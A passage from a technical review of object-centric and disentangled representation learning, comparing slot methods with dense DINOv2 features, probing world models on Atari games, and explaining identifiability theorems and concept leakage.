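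A high average accuracy can also hide systematic errors. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe links nearby patches of an object more reliably than distant ones. The probability of linking two patches of the same object at distance $d$ roughly follows

$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

With the newer DINOv3 on everyday photographs from COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for patches more than fifteen apart. On ADE20K, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of pairs within the smallest objects and 61.6% within the largest. It also separated two objects of the same class less reliably than two of different classes, by 12 to 13 percentage points.

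Singal's results suggest that, in games, the probe might split a long platform into several pieces or merge two identical balls. Very small objects are also a problem because the probe cannot divide a patch. Li and colleagues used patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and Pong's ball covers only a fraction of that area at the game's native resolution.

### Slots against dense features

If pretrained networks already group patches, adding slots might do more harm than good. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, tested this by connecting patch features and slots to language models and asking questions about photographs. They first trained a small network to convert visual vectors into a form the language model could take as input, then trained it together with the language model on example questions and answers. The language model is a powerful probe that can test many abilities without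 a new classifier for each one.

They compared four slot methods with the dense features on which each was built. SPOT uses the original DINO, and DINOSAURv2, FT-DINOSAUR and GLASS use DINOv2. The language models were Phi-4, Vicuna and three sizes of Qwen2.5. POPE asks whether an object is present, CV-Bench tests counting and spatial relations, and GQA asks questions that take several steps to answer. RefCOCO asks the model to locate the object that a phrase describes. The scores with Phi-4 were:

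| Representation | POPE | CV-Bench | GQA | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, dense | 86.8 | 62.9 | 61.9 | 65.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 82.5 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 43.9 |
| GLASS | 81.6 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 39.3 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 81.8 | 57.8 | 53.7 | 31.0 |
| DINO, dense | 80.2 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 46.2 |
| SPOT | 79.9 | 54.4 | 48.8 | 25.5 |

On RefCOCO, dense features from even the older DINO beat every slot method built on DINOv2. Slots also did poorly at counting, which a list of objects ought to make easy. On the counting part of CV-Bench, dense DINOv2 features scored 56.1 and the best slot method scored 46.4.

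Larger language models made better use of the dense features. Between the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the RefCOCO score rose from 59.3 to 69.5 with dense features and from 35.7 to 41.4 with FT-DINOSAUR. The slots appear to lack information about position that a better language model could use. Dey and colleagues found further evidence of this in the language model's internal state, which correlated with the position of the object in question at up to about 0.25 with dense features but below 0.13 with slots.

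Dey and colleagues write that slots do worse than dense features in every setting, but the gap was sometimes very small. With Vicuna, GLASS slots scored 1,654 on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, against 1,661 for dense features. Slots sometimes did better on questions about depth and distance. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, FT-DINOSAUR slots scored 58.8 on distance, against 55.3 for dense features.

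They also compared how well each representation groups patches, using photographs from COCO with at least five labelled objects. For dense features they used the IsSameObject probe. For slot models, they counted two patches as belonging to the same object if both went to the same slot. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Large objects | Medium objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
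| Dense features with probe | 71.1 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 75.4 | 76.9 | 69.8 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.3 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| GLASS | 69.0 | 67.2 | 62.1 |

FT-DINOSAUR did better on large objects, which fits Singal's finding that the probe often fails to link distant patches. A slot can include both ends of a bus because each patch is assigned to a slot and doesn't have to match a patch at the other end. The comparison also favours dense features, since the probe was trained on outlined objects and the slot models had no labels. It shows that dense features contain the information needed for grouping, but extracting it with this probe requires supervision.

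A practical advantage of the probe over slots is that a user can change the grouping without retraining the vision network. Raising the probe's threshold gives smaller groups and lowering it gives larger ones. This fits Greff and colleagues' point that what counts as an object depends on the task. The choice of groupings is still limited, because Singal found that the probe links a part, such as a mug's handle, to the whole as readily as it links two patches of the whole.

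### Keeping the mask and replacing the vector

A slot model can fail because it draws the wrong boundaries or because its vectors leave out information about what lies inside them. To separate these causes, Dey and colleagues kept each slot's mask $M_j$ but replaced the slot's vector with the average of the frozen DINOv2 vectors $f_i$ inside the mask:

$$z_j = \frac{1}{|M_j|}\sum_{i \in M_j} f_i.$$

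With Vicuna and seven slots, the results were:

| Masks from | Vector | MME | POPE | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | Slot | 1,436 | 82.3 | 55.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Average of patches | 1,614 | 83.0 | 58.5 |
| DINOSAURv2 | Slot | 1,510 | 82.6 | 56.5 |
| DINOSAURv2 | Average of patches | 1,537 | 82.4 | 56.2 |

Averaging clearly helped FT-DINOSAUR but made little difference for DINOSAURv2, so the loss of information does not seem inherent in slots. The difference may be due to vector length, since FT-DINOSAUR's slots have 256 numbers and DINOSAURv2's have 768. Another possible reason is that FT-DINOSAUR fine-tunes its encoder, which may discard some of what DINOv2 had learned.

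The same table also contains evidence for the other side. The two rows with averaged patches use the same kind of vector and differ only in their masks. FT-DINOSAUR's masks fit objects better, with an overlap score of 36.3 against 27.7, and they gave better results on all three tests. Finding the right objects therefore helps even when the underlying features are very good.

Seven averaged vectors also came close to the full grid of dense features on MME and CV-Bench, where the dense features scored 1,661 and 59.2. The dense features had a larger lead on POPE, where they scored 86.8. Averaging still produces an object-centric representation, with one vector per object, so these results suggest that the best approach may be to represent objects separately without training special vectors for them. But averaging may not preserve position well. In a smaller experiment with CLIP features, averaged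 patches scored 9.4 on RefCOCO, compared with 10.5 for slots and 12.0 for dense features.

With dense features, irrelevant parts of an image can interfere with a model's answers. When Dey and colleagues blacked out the parts of an image that a question didn't mention, two standard vision-language models that use dense features improved by 1 to 3 points on POPE and by about 1 point on CV-Bench. Swapping the background vectors after encoding had a similar effect, so at least part of the interference arises in the language model. A policy that receives the whole feature grid could suffer the same interference, and object masks could help by controlling which patches it receives.

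### Where slots still do better

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, ran a similar test and reached a milder conclusion. With Qwen2-7B, dense DINOv2 features scored 61.8 on GQA using 196 vectors, and the best slot model scored 58.3 using seven. A version given noise instead of the image scored 40.3, so the slots kept more than four fifths of the dense features' gain over noise.

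The small number of vectors does not seem to be the only problem, because adding slots did not close the gap. When Dey and colleagues increased FT-DINOSAUR's slots from 7 to 64 and then 144, the CV-Bench score rose from 55.5 to 57.3 and then fell to 56.9. The extra slots made it easier to read an object's category and position with a linear probe, but they hardly improved the language model's answers.

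Slots have a clearer advantage when training data or computation is limited. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, asked questions about objects with new combinations of familiar properties. A model might have seen red cubes and blue spheres in training, for example, and then have to answer questions about blue cubes. They trained small transformers on either dense DINOv2 features or seven DINOSAURv2 slots. One set of rendered scenes, CLEVRTex, came in three versions, with fewer combinations in training making the test harder. The percentages of correct answers were:

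| Answering model | Representation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Dense | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| 2 layers | Slots | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| 5 layers | Dense | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| 5 layers | Slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

The slots helped the smaller model most. When the model had five layers and training included many combinations, the dense features did better. The differences were smaller on two other sets of scenes. Kapl and colleagues also trained the slot models on images from each test world, whereas the slots in *Lost in the Slots* came from models trained on general image collections.

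Many policy networks are closer in size to these small transformers than to a language model with billions of parameters, so the advantage could carry over to agents. The language-model tests can't show whether it does, because they use still images and require no actions. That requires direct comparisons on control tasks, such as those between DINO-WM, which plans with dense features, and planners that use slots.

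### Reading game states out of world models

Networks that learn only to predict a game can also contain readable information about objects. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete codes, and a transformer predicts the next codes. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Neither model has slots or labels for objects.

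Zhang recorded the internal vectors for 10,000 frames of each game and trained linear probes to predict object positions. The labels came from the game's memory, with the help of the variables that Anand and colleagues had identified. The table gives the best $R^2$ for Breakout, where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than guessing the average:

| Variable in Breakout | IRIS | DIAMOND |
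|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

In Pong, both models reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 for the ball's position. An $R^2$ of 0.58 is much less useful, because the typical error is $\sqrt{1 - 0.58}$, or about 65%, of the error from always guessing the average height. A rule that compares the ball's height with a cutoff would often give the wrong answer with errors that large.

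A probe can find information that the network never uses. Zhang therefore shifted IRIS's internal vectors in Breakout along the direction $\hat{w}$ that a probe had found,

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w},$$

and measured how much the predicted codes changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96. At the same setting, shifting along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of shifting along the ball's.

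This evidence is limited because the test measures only how much the prediction changes, not whether the predicted ball moves to the intended place. Zhang also reports no comparison with random directions, and a large enough shift in many directions would probably disturb the prediction.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter test. They edited a world model's internal state once to give one of two colliding objects a different velocity, then let the model predict twelve steps without further help. The model's predictions matched the intended future, and the edit passed controls such as random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. But edits to position failed these controls. The model was also small, received numbers instead of images, and had trained on examples of such changes.

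### What a probe leaves open

Reading objects out of a network still requires labels. The IsSameObject probe needs outlined objects, and Zhang's probes need positions from the game's memory. A researcher can add the labels after training and reuse the same network for many tasks, which takes less work than labelling every state an agent visits. But someone still has to decide what to label, and a probe can find only those things.

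A short list of inputs helps most when a policy relies on something unexpected, because a person can go through every input. The Darmstadt group's Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle. A probe for the ball's position could have scored almost perfectly on such an agent without revealing the problem. To find it, the developers would have had to suspect the opponent's paddle already, and then test whether changing it altered the agent's actions. Kapl and colleagues' DINOv2 features consist of 256 vectors with 384 numbers each, or 98,304 numbers in total, almost as many as the 100,800 in a raw Pong frame. Their seven slots contain 1,792 numbers in total.

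Good probe scores are also weak evidence that an agent will act well. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2026) compared four versions of a world model on a block-pushing task. The probe scores for positions and actions differed by at most 0.03 in $R^2$, but success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The planner chose actions by how close the predicted vector was to the goal's vector. The least successful version held nearly the same information as the others, but its distances tracked real progress less well. Another version ranked plans about as well as the best one but succeeded only 64% of the time, so better distances were not enough either.

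One way to make the policy depend on the probe's readings is to give it no other input. Such an agent is a concept bottleneck with a pretrained encoder, so it needs a list of named objects and relations, as the Darmstadt group's agents do. A policy that also receives the dense features may perform better, but the readings then only partly describe what it acts on.

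## Whether unlabelled images can determine the right factors and objects

Named states and probes get their meaning from labels, but a network that learns factors or slots without labels has only the images. Several different sets of latents might explain those images equally well. Researchers call the true latents identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly must recover them, up to harmless changes such as reordering. For separate factors, the basic result is negative. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2019) proves that for any set of independent factors, there is another set that thoroughly mixes them and fits the images exactly as well. Other results show that objects can be identifiable, but only under certain conditions on how they appear in the image.

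### A rotation that leaves no trace

Suppose that a ball's height $z_1$ and a paddle's height $z_2$ vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives two new latents:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The probability density of the original pair is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard normal variables. A decoder that receives $u_1$ and $u_2$ can rotate them back and draw the picture as before, so it produces the same images with the same probabilities.

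Yet each new latent mixes the heights of the ball and the paddle. If the ball rises from 0 to 1 while the paddle stays at 0, both new latents change, from (0, 0) to (0.71, −0.71). An encoder that outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ is perfectly disentangled if those were the true factors but completely entangled if the true factors were $u_1$ and $u_2$, and we can't tell from the images which pair is the true one.

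A plain autoencoder's training objective doesn't rule out any invertible mixing of the factors. A VAE's prior requires independent latents with a fixed distribution, but the rotated latents also meet that requirement, so the prior doesn't prevent mixing. Adding more images doesn't help. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of labelled examples grows.

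The normal distribution is unusually symmetric. If the two heights were uniform between 0 and 1, their possible values would fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would produce a diamond, which would give the mixing away. The general proof avoids this by converting the latents to normal ones and back:

1. Replace each latent by its percentile, which is uniform whatever the original distribution was.
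2. Replace each percentile by the standard normal value at that percentile.
3. Rotate the normal values.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

If the ball's uniform height is 0.84 and the paddle's is 0.5, the corresponding normal values are 1 and 0. The rotation turns these into 0.71 and −0.71, and converting back to uniform values gives mixed latents of 0.76 and 0.24. If the ball then drops to 0.16 and the paddle doesn't move, the mixed latents become 0.24 and 0.76. Both have changed, but over the whole dataset they are still uniform and independent. With two latents, any rotation angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees works, so there are infinitely many such mixtures. With more latents, the proof needs a rotation matrix with no zero entries, and the 2019 paper constructs an infinite family of these.

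The theorem covers continuous, independent factors, and its authors expect something similar to hold for dependent ones. A predecessor is the 1999 result by Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen, who showed that nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent signals from an unknown mixture, has many solutions. According to *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021), the newer theorem also shows that some of these solutions entangle every latent with every factor, and it allows randomness in how the factors produce the image.

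### Twelve thousand models

Locatello recalls in this thesis that the theorem came before the experiments. β-VAE and its relatives still seemed to separate factors, so the researchers set out to find the "secret ingredient" that let them. They trained six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven datasets, using six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each strength. A random seed fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. This produced more than 12,000 models, all with the same network architecture and ten latents.

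No method was consistently best, and the choice of method explained an average of 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting.

Users without labels can't deal with this variation by training many models and keeping the best, because the scores require the true factors. Locatello and colleagues checked whether reconstruction error, the KL term, the VAE's bound or the total correlation could replace the scores, and found no consistent relationship. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a labelled dataset and applying them to a new one. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 59.3% of trials, only slightly better than the 50% expected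 by chance. Even on the same dataset with a new seed, the figure was 80.7%.

These methods penalise dependence between sampled latents, which include added noise, but a policy usually receives the means. As the penalty grew, the sampled latents became less correlated while the means generally became more correlated, except in DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly. A policy can therefore receive correlated inputs even when the training objective penalises dependence.

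*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer version of the study, reached the same conclusions with more than 14,000 models and eight datasets.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem concerns arbitrary datasets, and Locatello and colleagues stress in their commentary that it does not account for the structure that real images may have. They also stress that some models may naturally settle on the true factors instead of a mixture of them. This requires a model that prefers one solution over the others and a dataset for which that solution is right.

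The mechanism that Rolínek and colleagues found in β-VAE helps disentangle factors only when they affect the image to different degrees. Nobody can tell from the training objective alone whether the factors in a given dataset meet this condition.

Locatello's thesis reports that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough to train and select disentangled models on the seven datasets studied, even when the labels were imprecise. Locatello also came to doubt that fully unsupervised learning is common, since people who collect data usually know something about how it was produced. Several methods use such knowledge in place of labels.

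### Pairs of images that differ in a few factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images instead of single images. The second image has the same values as the first for a random subset of factors, and new values for the other $k$, drawn from the same distributions. The method does not require labels showing which factors changed.

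Pairs of images distinguish the true factors from the rotated ones. Suppose exactly one height changes in each pair, so only the ball moves in some pairs and only the paddle moves in others. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ were the true factors, changing $u_1$ alone would move the ball and the paddle together by the same amount. The dataset contains no such pairs, so a model built on $u_1$ and $u_2$ can't fit the pairs, even though it fits the single images perfectly.

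The general theorem guarantees recovery of the true factors up to reordering and a change of scale for each one. It assumes that the factors are continuous and independent, that each image determines its factors, and that $k$ is fixed and known. The changes must also vary enough that, for every factor, there is some chance of finding two pairs of images whose unchanged factors have only that factor in common. Two factors that always change together don't meet this condition. If Pong's ball always moves diagonally, both its coordinates change between any two consecutive frames, and the theorem doesn't exclude latents that mix them. The ball's position also isn't sampled independently in each frame, since it stays close to where it was in the previous one.

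The practical method, Ada-GVAE, estimates which factors changed between two images. It encodes both images and computes, for each latent, the KL divergence between the two encoded distributions. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergences. With divergences of 4.1, 0.3 and 0.1 nats, the threshold is 2.1, so the method treats the last two latents as unchanged and, for each of them, replaces the two images' distributions with their average. The decoder then has to reconstruct both images. Since an averaged latent has the same distribution for both, any difference between the images has to be encoded in the latents that were not averaged.

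Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs of images and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models, using five datasets that included photographs of a real robot arm. The models trained on pairs were clearly more disentangled, and they mostly did best with β = 1, without the extra penalty that β-VAE relies on. Models with low reconstruction error on pairs tended to be well disentangled, so the researchers could select models without labels. The method worked better when fewer factors changed between the two images. An older method that needs to be told which factors changed did markedly worse when that information was incomplete, for example when it was told of only one of several changes.

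These results are much more reliable than the unsupervised ones. However, the researchers made the pairs by resampling known factors, which guaranteed most of the theorem's conditions, and those conditions may not hold in ordinary video.

### Time and context

Work on nonlinear independent component analysis has relied on other kinds of information. In a setup by Hyvärinen and colleagues, which Locatello and colleagues compare with their own, every observation comes with an additional known variable $c$, and the factors must be independent of each other once $c$ is known:

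$$p(z \mid c) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid c).$$

For example, let $c$ be the level of a game. Suppose the ball's height has variance 4 and the paddle's has variance 1 in level 1, and the two variances swap in level 2. The rotated latents are uncorrelated over both levels together, but their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 within level 1 and 1.5 within level 2. The true heights have zero covariance in both levels, so only they meet the requirement. If the level scaled both variances equally, it would not help rule out this rotation.

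Changes over time can also help separate the factors. Suppose the ball's height has a correlation of 0.5 with its own value one step later, and the paddle's height, which changes more slowly, has a correlation of 0.9. If the two move independently, the ball's height at the current step is uncorrelated with the paddle's height at the next. But $u_1$ at the current step has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 with $u_2$ at the next, which shows that they mix the two heights. The test needs factors that change at different rates, so it wouldn't separate two paddles whose heights change at the same rate.

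These calculations cover only rotations. Recovering factors from nonlinear mixtures requires stronger conditions and still relies on the factors being independent, which they often aren't in games. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so their heights are strongly correlated in nearly every recording. An agent can break some of these correlations by acting.

### Actions as experiments

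*Independently Controllable Factors* suggested that an agent could discover factors by trying actions and observing what they change. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018) present the same hypothesis in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*. They expect some aspects of the environment to each have a policy and a learned feature such that following the policy changes that feature and disturbs the others as little as possible. They train policies and features to match in this way, without needing a reward from the environment.

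In the rotated example, the agent can control the paddle's height separately, but not $u_1$ or $u_2$, because moving only the paddle changes both. Identifying factors this way requires actions, or sequences of actions, that affect one factor at a time. A robot that can move a cup only by holding it, for example, always moves its hand along with the cup.

Some things also change by themselves. *From Pixels to Factors* illustrates its method with a desk lamp that has one switch for power and another for warm or cold light. The lamp occasionally turns on or changes colour without anyone touching it. Comparing what happens after pressing the power switch with what happens after doing nothing isolates the switch's effect, and the same comparison works for the colour switch. The method can't isolate the lamp's weight or shape because neither switch affects them.

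This limit is serious for a policy that people want to inspect. *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (2018) found that the method of Thomas and colleagues leaves out obstacles that the agent can't control. It adds a second network to represent them. The two networks separated the factors in simulations, but only when training started from the parameters of the original method. In Pong, an agent controls its own paddle directly, affects the ball only by hitting it, and has no control over the opponent's paddle. Actions would therefore help least with the opponent's paddle, which is the variable that misled the Pong agents the Darmstadt group studied.

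### When a slot must contain one object

Whereas the approaches above add information about the factors, *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) makes assumptions about how objects appear in images and leaves the factors almost unrestricted. Objects can depend on each other in any way as long as every combination of positions remains possible. For example, a paddle can tend to follow the ball.

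They describe each object by a true slot $z_k$, a vector of its properties, and let a smooth, invertible function $f$ turn all the slots into an image. An encoder achieves slot identifiability if each true slot corresponds to exactly one learned slot:

$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k),$$

where $h_k$ is smooth and invertible. The learned slot then contains everything about one object and nothing about any other.

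Their theorem needs two properties of the images. Compositionality means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. Which slot that is can change from scene to scene as objects move. Irreducibility means that the parts of one object share information. To define it, Brady and colleagues use the Jacobian $J$, the table that shows how much each pixel changes when each latent changes. Its rank, for a group of pixels, counts how many independent numbers are needed to describe how these pixels can change. However one divides an object's pixels into two groups $A$ and $B$, the ranks must satisfy

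$$\text{rank}\, J_{A \cup B} < \text{rank}\, J_A + \text{rank}\, J_B.$$

A shaded ball, for example, has a horizontal position, a vertical position and a brightness. All three can be determined from either half of the ball, so each half has rank 3, and so does the whole. Since 3 is less than 3 + 3, the ball counts as one object. If a slot held two separate balls, each would have rank 3 and the pair would have rank 6, which is not less than 3 + 3, so the slot would count as holding two objects.

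Under these conditions, any encoder achieves slot identifiability if it loses no information and its decoder is also compositional. Suppose that two true slots have three numbers each and that a learned slot, also with three numbers, covers a whole ball and half of a block. It would need three numbers for the ball and three more for the half block, so part of the information has to come from the other slot. Some pixels then depend on both slots, which a compositional decoder doesn't allow. The same requirement excludes the rotated latents, because if one slot held $u_1$ and the other $u_2$, every pixel that shows the ball would depend on both.

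Brady and colleagues measure how far a decoder is from being compositional. For each pixel and each pair of slots, they multiply the strengths of the pixel's responses to the two slots, then add up the products. The sum is zero only if the decoder is compositional. They trained 180 models on artificial data with two, three or five slots. Models with both a low reconstruction error and a low sum recovered the true slots, even when the slots depended on each other. In images with two to four coloured shapes, Slot Attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder showed the same general pattern, although none of them was trained to reduce the sum. Training large models to reduce it directly would take a lot of computation.

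The argument assumes that the learned slots have no spare capacity, but in practice they have plenty. In the test with coloured shapes, each object had five properties and each slot had 16 numbers. Brady and colleagues found that slots also held information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored. The masks can therefore look perfect even when a slot named "ball" also contains information about the opponent's paddle. A policy receives the slots, not the masks, so it can use this information without anyone noticing.

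### Combinations that training did not show

An agent will meet arrangements of objects that were absent from its training images. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) study when slots remain correct for such arrangements. They assume that training shows every state of each object but not every combination of states. Recordings of a good Pong player nearly meet this assumption, because the ball and the paddle each appear at every height but the paddle is seldom far from the ball.

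Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem adds two requirements to the conditions of Brady and colleagues, one for the decoder and one for the encoder. The decoder must be additive, meaning it draws each slot separately and adds up the pictures. If it has learned to draw a ball at the top and a paddle at the bottom, it can then draw an image with both. The encoder must be able to infer the slots from such images, which training on the original images doesn't ensure. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore take slots from two training images, combine them at random, decode the combination and train the encoder to recover the slots from the resulting image.

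They tested these requirements on Slot Attention with images of two shapes. Slot Attention's usual decoder is not additive, because it normalises the masks across slots. The encoder's output also varies because the starting slots are random, so one version used fixed ones. The table shows $R^2$, where 1 is perfect, for predicting the true properties from the slots and for reconstructing the image. All versions scored 0.99 on both for familiar combinations.

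| Version of Slot Attention | Properties, new combinations | Reconstruction, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Also trained on recombined slots | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Also with fixed starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The standard model's near-perfect score on familiar scenes did not predict the drop. An additive decoder alone barely helped, and most of the gain in reading properties came from training the encoder on recombined slots. The experiment used only two shapes on a black background, which is much simpler than a real scene. In more complex scenes, random recombination could produce nonsensical images, such as one with two backgrounds.

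### What a recovered slot leaves open

Slot identifiability allows the learned slots to come in any order, so it doesn't determine which slot a policy should read to find the ball. It also allows any smooth, invertible coding $h_k$ inside a slot. If the ball's true slot is its position $(x, y)$, a learned slot with $(x + y,\; x - y)$ also satisfies the definition, though neither number is the ball's height. The rotation that prevented unsupervised factor learning is therefore still possible inside each slot, so a model needs labels or further assumptions, such as those behind LinSlot, to separate an object's properties.

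The coding may differ between slots, because the theorem has a separate $h_k$ for each object. Slot Attention's shared weights encourage a common format, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

A method can recover each factor in its own latent and still put the factors on different scales. Under the theorem for image pairs, one latent could be the ball's height in pixels and another the cube of the paddle's height. A rule that compares one latent with a cutoff would still work with a different cutoff, but the difference between the two latents would not be a distance, so a rule couldn't use it to test whether the ball is above the paddle. The Darmstadt group's decision trees were small because they used relations like this one, which need a common scale that these theorems don't guarantee.

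### Occlusion, shadows and reflections

Compositionality fails wherever two objects affect the same pixel. Brady and colleagues give reflections and translucent objects as examples. A pixel where a red ball shows through a green bottle depends on the colours of both. Shadows cause the same problem, since the brightness of a shaded patch of table depends on the table's colour and on the position of the lamp or cup casting the shadow.

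When one opaque object occludes another, a pixel well inside the covered area depends only on the front object. A pixel at the border depends on both, because a small movement of the front object reveals or hides the one behind. Every object also covers part of the background, so nearly every photograph with a varied background contains such borders. If an object is completely hidden, the image contains no information about where it is. The map from slots to images is then not invertible, and no encoder can recover the object from a single frame.

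Additive decoders also handle occlusion poorly. They render each slot separately and add the results, so one object can't hide another unless the slots interact. The normalised masks in Slot Attention exist partly to handle this, but they break the condition that supports generalisation to new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues excluded overlapping objects from their images, and they consider it a key open question how slots could interact without losing the guarantee.

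If a decoder treats all slots alike, swapping two of them leaves the image unchanged. The image therefore can't determine which slot held which object, so the decoder is not strictly invertible. Brady and colleagues expect that they can adapt their theorem to this case, which includes Slot Attention, but they have not proved it.

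## Whether learned units match what people would name

A network can recover the factors that generated its images, up to order and scale, and still produce latents that its users can't name if they have no words for those factors. Claims about readable representations often fail to distinguish between latents that are independent of one another, latents that match the factors that generated the data, and latents that match a person's concepts. The rotated ball and paddle heights were independent but matched no true factor.

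### Factors and concepts

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use a causal diagram to separate the factors that generate an image from the concepts people use to describe it. Background causes, such as how someone collected the images, influence the generating factors, which produce the image. The network then turns the image into latents, and a person turns it into concepts. People name their concepts, and nothing in the diagram forces these to match the generating factors. For example, a colour-blind person can't distinguish some of the wavelengths that make up an image. Nearly everyone uses the concept "redness" to describe a ripe apple, but the apple's appearance is caused by biological processes that few people know about, and redness is not one of them.

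Factors can be correlated without being entangled. In a set of images showing mostly red cubes and blue balls, colour predicts shape, but repainting a cube doesn't change its shape. Marconato and colleagues count such factors as disentangled because changing one doesn't change the others. A method that penalises correlated latents would discourage a model from correctly learning one latent for colour and another for shape from these images.

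They call latents aligned with a person's concepts if each latent $m_j$ has the form

$$m_j = \mu_j(h_{\pi(j)}, n_j),$$

where $h_{\pi(j)}$ is a single concept, $n_j$ is noise, and $\mu_j$ on average always rises or always falls as the concept increases. To see why this helps a person name the latents, imagine giving her one knob per concept and a display of the latents. She turns the knob for the ball's height, sees one number rise steadily, and writes "ball height" next to it.

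Alignment is a stronger condition than disentanglement, which requires only that each latent respond to at most one factor of variation. For example, a latent that records the ball's vertical distance from the middle of the Pong screen, $|y - 105|$, is disentangled because it depends only on the ball's height. But its value is 63 at both $y = 42$ and $y = 168$, so a person who labels it "height" will misread every rule that uses it.

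People can also understand some mixtures of latents. An object's position still makes sense in rotated or polar coordinates, so Marconato and colleagues allow mixing within a block of related latents if a person can predict the result. They have no formula for which mixtures qualify and suggest user studies to find out.

Correct names for latents don't guarantee that editing them works as expected. For example, a representation may have correctly named latents for the temperature and colour of a piece of metal. Heating the metal changes its colour, but raising the temperature latent leaves the colour latent unchanged unless the network also models the link between them.

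Whether learned units match the concepts people would name depends on who reads the explanations. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which most patients wouldn't understand. Concept labels usually come from a general source rather than from the reader, so a network's units can match the labels perfectly and still not match the reader's concepts. The match can be approximate, though, and it needs to cover only the concepts that appear in the explanations.

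Naming the latents of an aligned representation takes few labelled examples. With ten yes-or-no concepts, changing each concept once is enough to find its latent, whereas an unaligned representation may require up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, labelled examples. One can measure alignment with Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score, using a linear predictor. A high score implies alignment, but an aligned latent can score lower if it is a nonlinear function of its concept, such as the cube of the ball's height.

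### When a latent carries more than its name

Suppose a latent named "ball height" outputs 42.2 when the ball is at 42 and moving down, and 41.8 when it is at 42 and moving up. Every reading is correct to the nearest pixel, and a probe for height would score almost perfectly. But a neural policy can get the ball's direction from the digit after the decimal point. Someone who checks the policy's inputs sees only a height and concludes that the agent ignores movement. If she overwrites a reading with exactly 42, she also erases the direction, and the agent may do something she can't explain.

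This is concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues define it by comparing two predictors of a property $Y$ that the latents $M$ should not reveal. One predictor $q$ receives the latents, and the other, $r$, has to guess without them:

$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}[\log q(Y|M)] - \max_r \mathbb{E}[\log r(Y)].$$

If the ball moves up half the time, guessing its direction gives an average log probability of $-\ln 2$. The latent reveals the direction with certainty, which gives 0, so the leakage is 0.69 nats, or one bit. The test scenes must vary direction independently of height. Otherwise the true height could help predict the direction, and a latent that encodes only height would seem to leak.

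Some researchers attribute leakage to representing discrete concepts with continuous numbers, and rounding the latent would remove the leakage in this example. Marconato and colleagues think the underlying fault is that the latent depends on something other than the concept it is named after. Rounding would not help if the network shifted its output by a whole pixel.

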